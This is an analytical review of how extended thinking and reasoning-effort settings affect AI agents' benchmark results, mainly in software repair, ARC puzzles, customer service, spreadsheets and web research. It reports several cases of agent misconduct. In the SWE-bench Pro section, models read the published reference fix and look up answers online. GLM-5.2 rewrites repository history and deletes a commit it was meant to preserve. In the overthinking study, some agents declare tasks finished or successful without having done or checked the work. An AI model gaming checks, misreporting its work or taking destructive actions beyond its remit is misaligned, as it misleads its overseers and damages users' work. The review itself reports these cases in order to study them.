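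With 64,000 thinking tokens, Opus 4.5 scored 80.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Anthropic trained the model on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but not specifically for ARC-AGI-2, where Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had scored 13.6%. ARC Prize charts each reasoning model at several thinking budgets or effort levels. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the resulting curves typically level off as thinking time increases, so increasing the budget makes the most difference when it is small.

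Grid puzzles, like AIME problems, are self-contained, so thinking for longer can be enough. In a repository, the model can often find a mistake faster by running the code. This is the most natural explanation for the difference, and it fits the earlier results for o1 and R1. But "no thinking" also means something different in an agent than on a contest problem.

### What remains when thinking is off

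With thinking off, Opus 4.5 can still reason in the text it writes between tool calls, and in SWE-bench it may do so dozens of times before submitting a fix. In the AIME transcript, even with thinking on, the thinking channel contained only the factorization $2025 = 3^4 \cdot 5^2$. Opus 4.5 did the rest of the work, including the mistake, in its visible answer, so the thinking setting doesn't fully determine where the model reasons.

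Opus 4.5 also has an "effort" parameter, which still applies when thinking is off and controls how many tokens the model spends on thinking, tool calls and visible text. The default is high. Vals AI's pages for the thinking and nonthinking variants both list high effort, so the nonthinking model was not set to be brief.

CyberGym tests whether an agent can find known vulnerabilities in open-source software from a general description of the weakness. Anthropic ran its 1,505 tasks with "no thinking", and Opus 4.5 solved 50.63%, but the model also had a "think" tool. The tool only adds a passage of the model's reasoning to the history it reads on later steps. The score therefore measures performance with extended thinking off but another form of thinking available.

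*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) measures how much a think tool helps on puzzles. Its harness divides each puzzle among specialized roles and checks proposed solutions by running them. It solved 57.50% of the puzzles when one role had the tool. Without the tool, it solved 51.75% and cost 32% less. A single call solved 30.00% with a chain of thought and 15.50% without one.

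Most of the gain over a single chain of thought therefore came from dividing the work and running the candidates, which added 0.92 in log-odds, four times the scratchpad's 0.23. The scratchpad still made a real difference, because the interval around the 5.75-point drop excludes zero. The experiment doesn't show whether the scratchpad helped by allowing extra reasoning or by keeping that reasoning separate from the model's outputs.

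Opus 4.5 also keeps the habits it learned in training, though Anthropic publishes little about how it trained the model on software. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes the methods of MiniMax, a Chinese developer, in more detail. MiniMax turned code changes from real repositories into tasks with automatic tests, sometimes merging neighboring changes into one longer repair. It also reversed some bug fixes and had the agent write a test that failed on the broken code and passed on the repaired code. To train models on whole applications, MiniMax's experts wrote prompts telling a model to write a specification first, keep a to-do list and test its own work. MiniMax then removed parts of those instructions from the training examples so that the new model would learn to do these things unprompted.

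A model with that training plans by writing a to-do list into a file and checks its work by running a test, and it does both even with thinking switched off. If Anthropic's training has a similar effect, Opus 4.5 without thinking still benefits from much of the deliberation that developers once had to elicit with long chains of thought. The system card's comparison measures only what the separate thinking channel adds to that deliberation.

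### Thinking between tool calls

Early reasoning models thought once, before they answered. An agent can do better if it thinks again after each result. In interleaved thinking, the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls and keeps its earlier reasoning in context. For example, if an agent fixing a bug concludes that a variable never gets a value on one path, that conclusion is still in its context when the next test fails. If the harness deletes earlier thinking, the model sees only its commands and their results, and has to work out again why it ran them. Anthropic's default setup for testing Opus 4.5 included "interleaved scratchpads", so its thinking scores reflect reasoning during the task as well as at the start.

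MiniMax (2025) published a comparison for its M2 model, which ran once with the thinking from earlier turns kept and once with it discarded:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Kept | Discarded | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | repository bugs | 69.4 | 67.2 | 0.10 |
| xBench | search and professional tasks | 72.0 | 66.0 | 0.28 |
| GAIA | questions for a general assistant | 75.7 | 67.9 | 0.39 |
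| BrowseComp | hard web searches | 44.0 | 31.4 | 0.54 |
| τ² | simulated customer service | 87 | 64 | 1.33 |

The gain was smallest in software. If each condition was run once on the 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.9 points, so the 2.2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified could easily be chance. The 23-point gain in customer service is much harder to dismiss, although MiniMax did not give the number of runs and had a commercial reason to persuade other companies to support the feature.

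Losing earlier reasoning may hurt repository work less because the repository keeps a record of the agent's work. The agent can still read its edits and rerun the tests. A customer-service agent that loses its reasoning about which refund rule applies has no comparable record to consult. This explanation is plausible, but MiniMax did not test it.

M2 thought at every step in both conditions, so the comparison measures the benefit of keeping earlier thinking, not of thinking itself. The condition that discarded earlier thinking also differed from the one in which M2 works best, and a model can do badly simply because its input is unfamiliar.

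OpenAI makes a similar point about its own models, which keep their reasoning in the conversation history both in training and in its products. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that an agent must learn by exploring. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* gives a second cause, which is that the harness cut off the oldest part of long histories, whereas OpenAI normally summarizes them. OpenAI changed both settings at once, so its result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from retained reasoning.

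ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard setup for every developer to keep comparisons fair. Its leaderboard now includes both a Standard harness, in which the model carries forward notes it has chosen to keep, and a Provider Adapter harness, in which its reasoning stays available.

Results from smaller studies differ on how general the benefit is. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while solving problems, found that keeping the thinking helped on all seven of its benchmarks, including a 3.2% improvement on the contest problems of MATH500. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) gave Qwen3.8-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, a goal to pursue over many turns of conversation with a simulated person. Keeping the earlier reasoning lowered the average result on three of four kinds of task, including persuading the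 other party to donate money, and raised it only in bargaining, from 0.51 to 0.57.

Old reasoning is probably useful when the facts and decisions it records remain true, as in a calculation or a long search. In a conversation, the other party keeps changing the situation, so an agent that rereads its old plan may stick to it for too long. These experiments concern the effect of keeping earlier reasoning. Only the comparison in Anthropic's system card tests whether extended thinking makes any difference on software tasks.

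### Could the benchmarks hide a gain?

SWE-bench Verified may have left little room for a gain. If the 82 or so tasks that OpenAI's audit judged extremely difficult or impossible were out of reach, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. Opus 4.5 reached 80.9% without thinking, so thinking could have added only about 3 points, and the interval includes gains of up to 1.9 points. On this reading, the Verified result is compatible with thinking removing as much as 60% of the avoidable failures.

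This objection is serious, but 84% was not a firm ceiling, since Vals AI later listed Claude Opus 5 at 97%. Memorized fixes may explain much of that score, but memorization could also hide a gain from extended thinking, because a model that remembers the original fix needs little reasoning and would do equally well in both modes. Anthropic deleted training documents in which more than 40% of the 20-token sequences also appeared in a benchmark, but this missed rephrased AIME solutions.

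SWE-bench Pro is better evidence against the ceiling objection than any argument about Verified. Opus 4.5 solved only about half of its problems, leaving plenty of room for improvement, yet the nonthinking mode scored 0.4 points higher. Pro doubtless has faulty tasks too, but they would have to be extremely common to hide a large effect. If a third of the problems were impossible, the model without thinking would still have failed sound problems worth about 15 points. A gain on the sound problems would appear in the total at two thirds of its size, so the 1.0-point limit in the table would become 1.5 points on those problems. Even under this harsh assumption, thinking would have added very little.

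A gain confined to the longest tasks is harder to rule out. OpenAI estimates that only 45 of the Verified tasks take a developer more than an hour. If thinking had raised success on those tasks by 10 points and had no effect on the rest, the overall score would have risen by 0.9 points, which is well within the error. Even a 20-point gain on them would have added only 1.8 points overall, which would have been barely detectable. The result on Pro is evidence against a large effect of this kind, because its problems are harder throughout. It isn't conclusive, because both benchmarks ask the agent for one self-contained change, which is unlike a week of work on a large system.

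The benchmarks could therefore have missed a small gain, or a larger one in a small class of long tasks, but they could not plausibly have missed a gain as large as the one reasoning models made in mathematics.

### Effort settings and later Claude models

Opus 4.5 responded to the effort setting but not to the thinking switch. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports Anthropic's claims that the model matched Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified at medium effort with 76% fewer output tokens, and beat it by 4.3 points at high effort with 48% fewer. Going from medium to high effort therefore took about 2.2 times as many tokens and gained about 4 points. The system card's scores, 80.9% and 77.2%, put the lead over Sonnet 4.5 at 3.7 points. If Anthropic averaged five trials here too, a difference of about 4 points is more than three standard errors.

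Using more tokens thus helped with software, but turning on extended thinking did not. Effort also governs tool calls, so a model at high effort may read more files, run more tests and write more reasoning between commands, any of which could account for the 4 points. For someone who wants better fixes from Opus 4.5, adjusting the effort seems a better first step than adjusting extended thinking.

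Later Claude models have less to gain from extra effort on puzzles because newer training has raised their starting scores. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the July 2026 model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both High and Max effort. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 88.3% at High and 90.4% at Max, which is about 18% fewer errors. The gain from one model to the next was much larger, since Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 eight months earlier with 64,000 thinking tokens.

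Making the same comparison for the newest models would require a harder software test than SWE-bench Verified. Opus 5 solves 97% of its tasks, which leaves only 15 where thinking could make a difference, and some of those may have no valid solution.

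## Reasoning effort settings and overthinking in coding agents

Claude Opus 4.5 fixed more bugs at high effort than at medium, but turning on extended thinking made no difference. OpenAI's models combine the two controls in a single reasoning effort setting, and its lowest level on recent models turns reasoning off. Higher effort usually improves results on hard software tasks, but it is less clear whether the improvement comes from longer thinking or from the extra actions the model takes.

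### How effort differs from a token cap

GPT-5, released in August 2025, let developers choose minimal, low, medium (the default) or high reasoning effort. At minimal, the model writes few or no reasoning tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* advises against using that setting for multi-step planning or work with many tools. GPT-5.1 added "none" in November 2025 and made it the default. Later models have levels above high, called xhigh (extra high) and sometimes max.

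An effort level is an instruction in the prompt, and it can be longer than GPT-OSS's single line. *What Is Reasoning* describes DwarfStar, a program for running DeepSeek's models. At maximum reasoning, DwarfStar adds a paragraph to the prompt telling the model to be very thorough and to test its logic against edge cases. The paragraph sets no limit on how long the model can reason.

A token cap is imposed from outside the model. In its own SWE-bench Verified runs, Epoch AI set separate limits of 2 million tokens for new input and output, including reasoning, and 20 million tokens for cached input. A model that exceeded either limit had to submit its current work on the next turn.

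In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models at different effort levels and found that effort behaves much more like a multiplier on thinking tokens than a cap. Suppose an easy bug takes 2,000 tokens of thinking and a hard one takes 40,000. A cap of 20,000 would leave the easy bug unaffected and cut the hard one off halfway. A setting that triples the thinking would use 6,000 tokens on the easy bug and 120,000 on the hard one, wasting the extra 4,000 on the easy bug.

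OpenAI had already tried to reduce overthinking by retraining GPT-5.1 to think less on easy requests. In its example, GPT-5 used about 250 tokens on a question about a one-line command, while GPT-5.1 used about 50, both at medium effort. The GPT-5.6 models that Sun and colleagues tested came out months later, so the retraining evidently didn't solve the problem for agents.

### OpenAI's scores at high effort

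OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) charts SWE-bench Verified results by effort level, but its tables, like those in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025), give scores only at high effort. The tables show how well models of different sizes do in mathematics and software at that setting, but not whether extra effort raises scores faster in one field than in the other. GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning training, is included for comparison, and the software scores leave out 23 tasks that did not run reliably on OpenAI's systems.

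| Model | AIME 2025, no tools | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.4% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5 nano (high) | 85.2% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5 mini (high) | 91.1% | 71.0% |
| o3 (high) | 88.9% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 94.6% | 74.9% |

GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, scores almost twice as high as GPT-4.1 on AIME but the same on SWE-bench Verified. The two models also differ in size and training data, so this isn't a controlled comparison of the effect of reasoning. Still, it suggests that a long chain of thought helps less in a repository than in a mathematics contest.

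AIME had little room left for improvement when GPT-5.1 was released, since GPT-5 at high effort missed fewer than two problems in 30 on average. GPT-5.1 scored 94.0% on AIME. On all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, it scored 76.3% and GPT-5 scored 72.8%, both at high effort and in the same harness. If OpenAI ran each model once, that 3.5-point gain is little more than one standard error. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.1 works longer than GPT-5 on these tasks.

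Better training can also reduce the effort a task requires. GPT-5 beat o3 on SWE-bench Verified with 22% fewer output tokens and 45% fewer tool calls, though GPT-5 also had a short prompt that stressed checking its solutions. The prompt didn't help o3. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) claims that GPT-5 uses 50 to 80% fewer output tokens than o3 across several fields, including agentic coding.

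OpenAI warns developers that some tasks benefit more than others from extra reasoning. Raising the effort setting above low barely improves results when the model only has to find something in a long document, but it adds several points on a visual reasoning benchmark.

### DeepSWE

The benchmark DeepSWE, from the data company Datacurve, shows more clearly how effort affects longer software work. According to Epoch AI, it has 113 tasks from 91 open-source repositories in five languages. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch, so no published fix exists for a model to memorize, and the agents have no internet access. Every model uses the same minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent, and attempts all the tasks four times at each effort level.

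DeepSWE's tasks are much harder than those in older benchmarks. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, solved 39% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro and none in DeepSWE.

theanonymousone1 (2026), in *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models*, reproduces the public leaderboard of June 20, 2026. Six of its nine entries appear below, each at the model's best effort level, with average costs, tokens and steps per task.

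| Model | Effort | Solved | Cost | Output tokens | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | max | 70% | $21.63 | 119,000 | 88 |
| GPT-5.5 | xhigh | 67% | $7.23 | 46,000 | 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | max | 59% | $13.22 | 135,000 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | xhigh | 52% | $5.65 | 71,000 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | medium | 37% | $7.34 | 276,000 | 86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 12% | $9.48 | 196,000 | 81 |

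The number of tokens a model writes is a poor predictor of how well it does compared with other models. The two Gemini models wrote the most and solved the fewest tasks, and GPT-5.5 nearly matched Claude Fable 5 with well under half the tokens. Each solved task cost about $11 with GPT-5.5 and $31 with Fable 5.

LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* (2026) records a test of one model at different effort levels, which Anthropic published on July 24, 2026. Judging by the date, the model must be Claude Opus 5. It scored 57.7% at low effort and 68.8% at maximum. With the same weights, it gained 0.48 in log-odds, about as much as o1 gained over GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified. If Anthropic averaged five trials at both levels, the gain is almost four standard errors and very unlikely to be chance.

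The DeepSWE result makes it hard to conclude from Claude Opus 4.5's null result that reasoning helps OpenAI's models with agentic software work but not Anthropic's. However, the model still solved 84% as many tasks at low effort as at maximum effort, and part of the gain from higher effort may come from extra tool calls instead of thinking.

### What the extra effort goes into

To see where the extra computation goes, Sun and colleagues ran each model on AIME 2026, science questions, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-bench Pro, changing only the effort level. The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's results on SWE-bench Pro. Its first three rows cover only the tasks that the model solved at every effort level, so the higher cost in those rows did not lead to more solved tasks.

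| GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Pro | Low | xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per task | $0.27 | $1.24 |
| Part of the cost that is input | $0.17 | $0.60 |
| Model calls per task | 14.7 | 28.4 |
| Tasks on which it read the reference fix | 15.9% | 75.0% |

Nearly half of the added cost is input, because the harness sends the whole history to the model with every call. Suppose each call adds $k$ tokens to the history. After $n$ calls the model has read about

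$$k(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens, so doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the reading. Going from 14.7 calls to 28.4 should multiply it by 3.6, and the input charge actually rose by a factor of 3.5. Much of what a user pays for at xhigh is therefore the cost of acting for longer.

Turning reasoning off does not reliably save money either. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna, another model in the family, averaged 21.5 calls on tasks it solved at every effort level, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much. A small amount of reasoning replaced many trial-and-error calls, which suggests that reasoning and acting can partly substitute for each other.

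The last row of the table is more worrying. SWE-bench Pro's original environment contains the repository's later history, including the developers' own fix, and Sol was far more likely to find and read that fix at xhigh. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and blocked most of the internet, Sol's success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, and it still tried to look up answers online on 68.2% of tasks. These percentages would fit a sample of 44 tasks, with the number solved falling from 34 to 26. All eight models did worse in the corrected environment at their highest effort.

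SWE-bench Pro scores may rise with effort partly because models search more persistently for the published fix. DeepSWE tasks have no published fix, so Anthropic's 11-point gain there is better evidence that more effort helps.

Sun and colleagues used a language model to label each step and found that all eight models did more verification on the corrected SWE-bench Pro at their highest effort setting than at a lower one. This was true both for tasks they passed at both settings and for tasks they failed at both. The checks don't always match what the benchmark tests. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, passed one Terminal-Bench task at lower effort. At maximum effort it did more checking, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit it was supposed to preserve.

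On Terminal-Bench, raising Sol's reasoning effort from high to xhigh gained five tasks and lost eight, so the total fell from 76 to 73 of 89. This is weak evidence that too much thinking does harm, because a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than half the time. Sun and colleagues ran each agentic task only once per effort level. When they examined four runs per task on DeepSWE, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce.

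One recommended strategy is to start at the lowest effort and move up only after a check shows that the attempt failed. This matched or beat fixed top effort for every model and benchmark tested. With a perfect check it could hardly do worse, because a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, including the one at top effort. The strategy is most useful where tests already exist, but many real tasks lack a reliable one.

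### Building a whole application

Mehta (2026), in *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, had agents build an application from scratch, a shared board where teams post and discuss notes in real time. All 90 runs used the same detailed specification. A human evaluator scored 14 features, giving each 3 points if it worked at once, 2 if it worked after one message describing the fault, and 1 if it still failed, for a maximum of 42.

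Only Claude Opus 4.7 ran at two effort levels, high and xhigh, with six runs in each of four conditions. The table shows how many runs had everything working on the first try.

| Condition | High | xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| Specification only | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| With a browser testing tool | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| With a long prompt asking for polished design | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| With a one-paragraph version of that prompt | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

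Mehta's headline result, a rise from 28% to 89%, covers the first three conditions. Mehta added a fourth several weeks later and reported it separately. Across all four, the rise is from 25% to 71%. The gain is still large, but extra effort did not help in the fourth condition, where the agent built more ambitious interfaces that were easier to break.

Most of the faults that xhigh effort avoided were in installing and starting the software. The browser tool couldn't find these because an application that fails to start has no page to test. Using the tool raised the median cost by 42% at high effort and 68% at xhigh without improving the score.

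Mehta attributes the improvement to deliberation, but the token counts make this uncertain. In the specification-only condition, the median run wrote 46,000 output tokens at high effort and 45,000 at xhigh, and took about nine minutes at both. Providers normally bill thinking as output, so the model probably did not think much longer at xhigh. It may have used the same amount of text for better checks.

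The study is also limited to one application and one evaluator, and Mehta did not randomize the conditions. Scores were close to the maximum, so the average rose only from 41.0 to 41.8 in the three main conditions. The main gain was a drop in human corrections from 16 across 18 runs to 3, which is useful for anyone supervising an agent.

### Overthinking in the first reasoning agents

The best-known evidence that reasoning can hurt coding agents comes from *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li et al., February 2025), which tested 19 models on SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands, a harness that lets the model run commands and edit files. The paper reports 4,018 recorded runs in its abstract but 3,908 in its results section.

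By overthinking, Cuadron and colleagues mean relying on internal reasoning when the agent should be getting feedback from its environment. They describe three patterns:

- **Analysis paralysis.** The agent keeps planning and hardly acts. In their illustration, it writes some 20 planning steps for adding a command-line option and then declares the task finished.
- **Rogue actions.** The agent issues several dependent commands at once without waiting to see whether the first one worked.
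- **Premature disengagement.** The agent gives up, or declares success, on the basis of what it expects to happen. One example agent hits a missing-file error and immediately quits.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each run for overthinking from 0 to 10, without being told whether the fix had worked. To check the scores, four experts rated 20 runs by hand, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.8 with the model's.

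Each extra point in a model's average overthinking score was associated with a drop of about 8 percentage points in issues resolved among reasoning models and about 16 among other models. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and the others 2.2, although Cuadron and colleagues describe the gap as nearly threefold.

This correlation is weak evidence that thinking causes failure. An agent that quits after one error gets a high score and also fails, so the score partly measures failure. Smaller models also scored higher than larger ones, and a weak model may fail more often and act less sensibly.

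In the same study, however, OpenAI's o1 resolved more issues at high effort than at low effort (29.1% against 21.0%) and had a lower overthinking score (2.43 against 2.77). The score's name is therefore misleading, because it mostly measures how poorly an agent uses feedback.

Cuadron and colleagues also ran o1 twice at low effort on each task and submitted the run with the lower score, which raised the success rate from 21.0% to 27.3%. The two runs cost $800 in total, compared with $1,400 for one pass at high effort. A perfect selector would have reached 32.0%, so choosing by score achieved a little over half of the possible gain.

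The method is sensible, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The percentages are consistent with a sample of about 100 tasks, where a 6-point difference is roughly one standard error. Choosing among four runs did slightly worse than choosing among three (29.3% against 30.3%), which also suggests noise.

A change in the harness made a much larger difference. When o1 at high effort called tools through OpenAI's native function-calling format instead of writing commands as structured text, its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7%, a gain of 0.80 in log-odds, and its overthinking score fell to 1.05. Many of the early failures probably happened because models had little practice with tools or had to use them in an unfamiliar format.

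The models in Cuadron and colleagues' study, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, had little or no training on long software tasks, and they could think instead of acting. On newer models, more effort usually means more action as well as more thinking. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, makes nearly twice as many calls at xhigh as at low effort. The overthinking that remains is mainly waste on easy tasks. OpenAI listed "less overthinking" among GPT-5.1's improvements in coding, but Sun and colleagues found that the highest effort could still cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest on tasks that a model solved at both settings.

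### When the clock runs out

Thinking also takes time, and some benchmarks limit it. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, ran into this in February 2026 while improving its own coding agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose 89 tasks have strict time limits. Trivedy (2026), in *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*, reports the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex:

| Setup | Score |
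|---|---|
| Original harness | 52.8% |
| xhigh effort throughout | 53.9% |
| High effort throughout | 63.6% |
| Final harness, with xhigh for planning and checking and high in between | 66.5% |

Trivedy attributes the low score at xhigh to timeouts. Extra reasoning can more than double the time and tokens an agent uses. If an agent needs 10 minutes for a task at high effort and 20 at xhigh, it will fail under a 15-minute limit even if every step is better. A developer can run several attempts in parallel, but a model has to write a single chain of thought in order, so extra processors do much less to shorten it.

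The fairer comparison for the mixed setting is with high effort throughout, which it beat by only 2.9 points, or about three tasks. Comparing its 66.5% with 53.9% probably greatly overstates its advantage. Trivedy reports that different ways of dividing the effort made no large difference in trial runs.

The other changes to the harness probably mattered more. In the most common failure, the agent wrote a solution, reread its code, decided it looked fine and stopped. LangChain told the agent to run tests and compare the output with the original request, and added a reminder that appears whenever the agent tries to finish. It also added a warning after repeated edits to the same file, because in some runs the agent had tried small variations of a broken approach more than ten times. With the same model throughout, the score rose by 0.57 in log-odds from the original harness to the final one.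 Some of that gain may come from the effort settings, since Trivedy doesn't give the level used in the original run.

LangChain also warned the agent as its time ran out, since models are bad at estimating how long their work takes. Trivedy notes that ordinary coding seldom has such strict limits. GPT-5.2-Codex might have done better at xhigh with more time, but LangChain reports no run without the limits. DeepSWE also counts timeouts as failures, so its scores at the highest effort levels may understate what the models can do with more time.

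## Customer service, spreadsheets, web research and professional tasks

A coding agent can usually run its program and read the error. In many other paid jobs, an agent gets little feedback before its work has consequences. A support agent can't test a cancellation before it cancels a customer's order, and an analyst may never learn that a table in the report was wrong. Thinking could matter more in these jobs because the model has to catch its own mistakes. The evidence supports this for some jobs but not for others.

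### Four tasks with and without thinking

Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Wide, Not Deep*, ran GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, with reasoning effort set to "none" and to medium. Everything else stayed the same, so the difference measures thinking at run time. They used four benchmarks:

- **ALFWorld** simulates a household in text. The agent gets an instruction such as "put a cool tomato in microwave" and has up to 40 commands to carry it out.
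- **SpreadsheetBench-Verified** contains real requests to change a workbook. The agent writes and runs Python code on a live copy of the file.
- **τ²-bench retail** puts the agent in an online shop's customer service. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent has tools for looking up accounts and orders.
- **τ²-bench telecom** is technical support in which both sides can act. Only the customer can change the settings on their phone, so the agent has to give instructions and work from what the customer reports.

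Each score is the average of three runs on 40 or 50 tasks. The token column shows how many times as much output the model wrote with thinking on as with it off.

| Benchmark | No thinking | Thinking | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 56.7% | 71.3% | 14.6 | 0.64 | 3.9× |
| SpreadsheetBench-Verified | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 | 0.67 | 3.4× |
| τ²-bench telecom | 19.2% | 45.0% | 25.8 | 1.24 | 5.1× |
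| τ²-bench retail | 32.5% | 35.0% | 2.5 | 0.11 | 3.0× |

The telecom gain is more than four standard errors, and the gains on ALFWorld and spreadsheets are between two and three. The retail gain is 3 more successes in 120 conversations, which could easily be chance.

Claude Opus 4.5 did not show these gains, fixing just as many bugs with extended thinking off. One likely reason for the difference is that GPT-5.4-mini writes very little without thinking. On ALFWorld it averaged 952 output tokens over 27 turns, or about 35 per turn, hardly more than the command itself. Opus 4.5 can still reason in the text between its tool calls, but turning thinking off removed nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's written reasoning.

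The benefit of thinking also depends on the model. Singh and colleagues repeated the study with Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, and thinking lowered its score on ALFWorld (from 82.7% to 77.3%) and on spreadsheets (from 64.0% to 56.0%). It raised the telecom score from 88.3% to 93.3% and the retail score from 60.0% to 63.3%. None of these differences exceeds 1.5 standard errors, so the two drops are weak evidence that thinking hurts Qwen, but they make a gain as large as GPT-5.4-mini's unlikely on ALFWorld and spreadsheets. On telecom, Qwen scored almost twice as high without thinking as GPT-5.4-mini did with it, so it had much less room to improve.

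### A written procedure in place of thinking

Singh and colleagues read the reasoning and found that the agents used much of it to work out the same procedures again in every run. The retail agent, for instance, repeatedly concluded that it shouldn't look up an account before the customer had given an email address. The researchers tested whether a model could get this knowledge from a text written once.

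Singh and colleagues gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5, transcripts from 35 to 50 training tasks per benchmark. In the main experiment, all transcripts came from runs without thinking. The coding agent wrote its own scripts to count types of error, detect loops and compare successes with failures. It then wrote 40 to 130 lines of rules, which they call a skill. They added the skill to the instructions of the model with thinking off and tested it on new tasks. Each skill cost between $1.28 and $2.44 to produce.

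| Benchmark | No thinking, with skill | Share of thinking's gain recovered | Tokens with skill | Tokens with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 78.7% | 150% | 832 | 3,723 |
| SpreadsheetBench-Verified | 56.0% | 68% | 831 | 3,291 |
| τ²-bench telecom | 33.3% | 55% | 597 | 2,143 |
| τ²-bench retail | 40.8% | over 300% | 565 | 1,615 |

The retail percentage means little because the gain was only three conversations. The ALFWorld result is more convincing, and the transcripts show why. In the tomato task, the model without the skill put the tomato in the microwave without cooling it, then issued "look" twenty times in a row until it ran out of steps. Under one rule in the skill, adjectives such as "cool" are actions the agent has to carry out. With that rule, the model cooled the tomato in the fridge and finished in 30 steps. Across all tasks that required such a change, the share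 in which the model skipped it fell from 35.9% to 11.5%.

Some of the rules have little to do with reasoning. The central rule for spreadsheets is to enter the formula in the workbook instead of only explaining it in the chat. A model can know the right formula and still not enter it, and longer reasoning is an inefficient way to fix that.

The skill recovered least on telecom, where thinking still led by 11.7 points. Singh and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to search that is specific to each case. The faulty line, the customer's plan and what the customer has just switched off differ in every conversation, so no fixed text can contain the answer. This explanation is sensible, but the gap is slightly less than two standard errors.

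Singh and colleagues explain the remaining 5.3 points on spreadsheets in the same way, but that gap is within the noise. The 68% score is also unreliable. When the coding agent also saw transcripts with thinking, it wrote a different spreadsheet skill that scored only 46.0%, barely above the 44.7% without a skill. They wrote only one skill per condition, so nobody knows how much a third skill's score would differ.

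The share recovered is also an indirect measure of what the thinking had been doing, because a skill can fix failures that thinking does not. This must have happened on ALFWorld, where the skill beat thinking. A cleaner test would give the same skill to the model with thinking on. If thinking then added nothing, it had probably been re-deriving the procedure. Singh and colleagues do not report this test.

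Claude Sonnet 5, a more capable model, wrote the rules and may have added knowledge of its own, but most of the rules quoted in the paper refer to specific failures in the logs. In the retail transcripts, 17 of the 18 tool errors came from the one bug that the first retail rule forbids. The prompt optimizer GEPA, a competing method, also used Sonnet 5 and recovered about 45% of the telecom gain. So on telecom, where thinking helped most, about half of the gain from thinking seems to be knowledge that someone can write down in advance.

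### Web research

FutureSearch, which sells research agents, tested effort levels on more than 150 web research tasks, such as finding a dataset or verifying a claim. Mühlbacher reported in *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* (February 2026) that three of four leading model families did no better at high effort than at low. After adding Claude Sonnet 4.6, he concluded in *More reasoning tokens helps Claude, but not GPT or Gemini* (2026) that only the Claude 4.6 generation benefits from higher effort.

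| Model | Score, low effort | Score, high effort | Cost per task, low | Cost per task, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1% | 55.0% | $0.24 | $0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.4% | 54.9% | $0.27 | $0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.9% | 54.8% | $0.31 | $0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 48.1% | $0.25 | $0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.9% | 47.9% | $0.05 | $0.14 |

Mühlbacher argues that finding information is the bottleneck in web research, so a model with a larger reasoning budget second-guesses good findings and chases marginal sources. The posts don't count how often this happens, but *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases that fit. In one, a model with thinking on searched for confirmation of a strong belief about part of a question, while the same model without thinking sent a neutral query and found the answer at once. In another,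 the model reasoned that an online document was inaccessible and gave up without trying to open it. These examples don't show how often thinking hurts a research agent.

The evidence that high effort makes GPT-5 and Gemini worse is weak. If each of the 150 tasks were simply right or wrong, the standard error of a difference between two scores would be almost 6 points. Partial credit and the use of the same tasks at both effort levels should reduce that considerably, but a fall of 1.5 or 2 points is still probably noise. The 1.9-point rise for Opus 4.6, which Mühlbacher calls meaningful, is probably noise too. The safest conclusion is that higher effort raised costs by half or more for every model and had little effect on accuracy, except perhaps for Sonnet 4.6.

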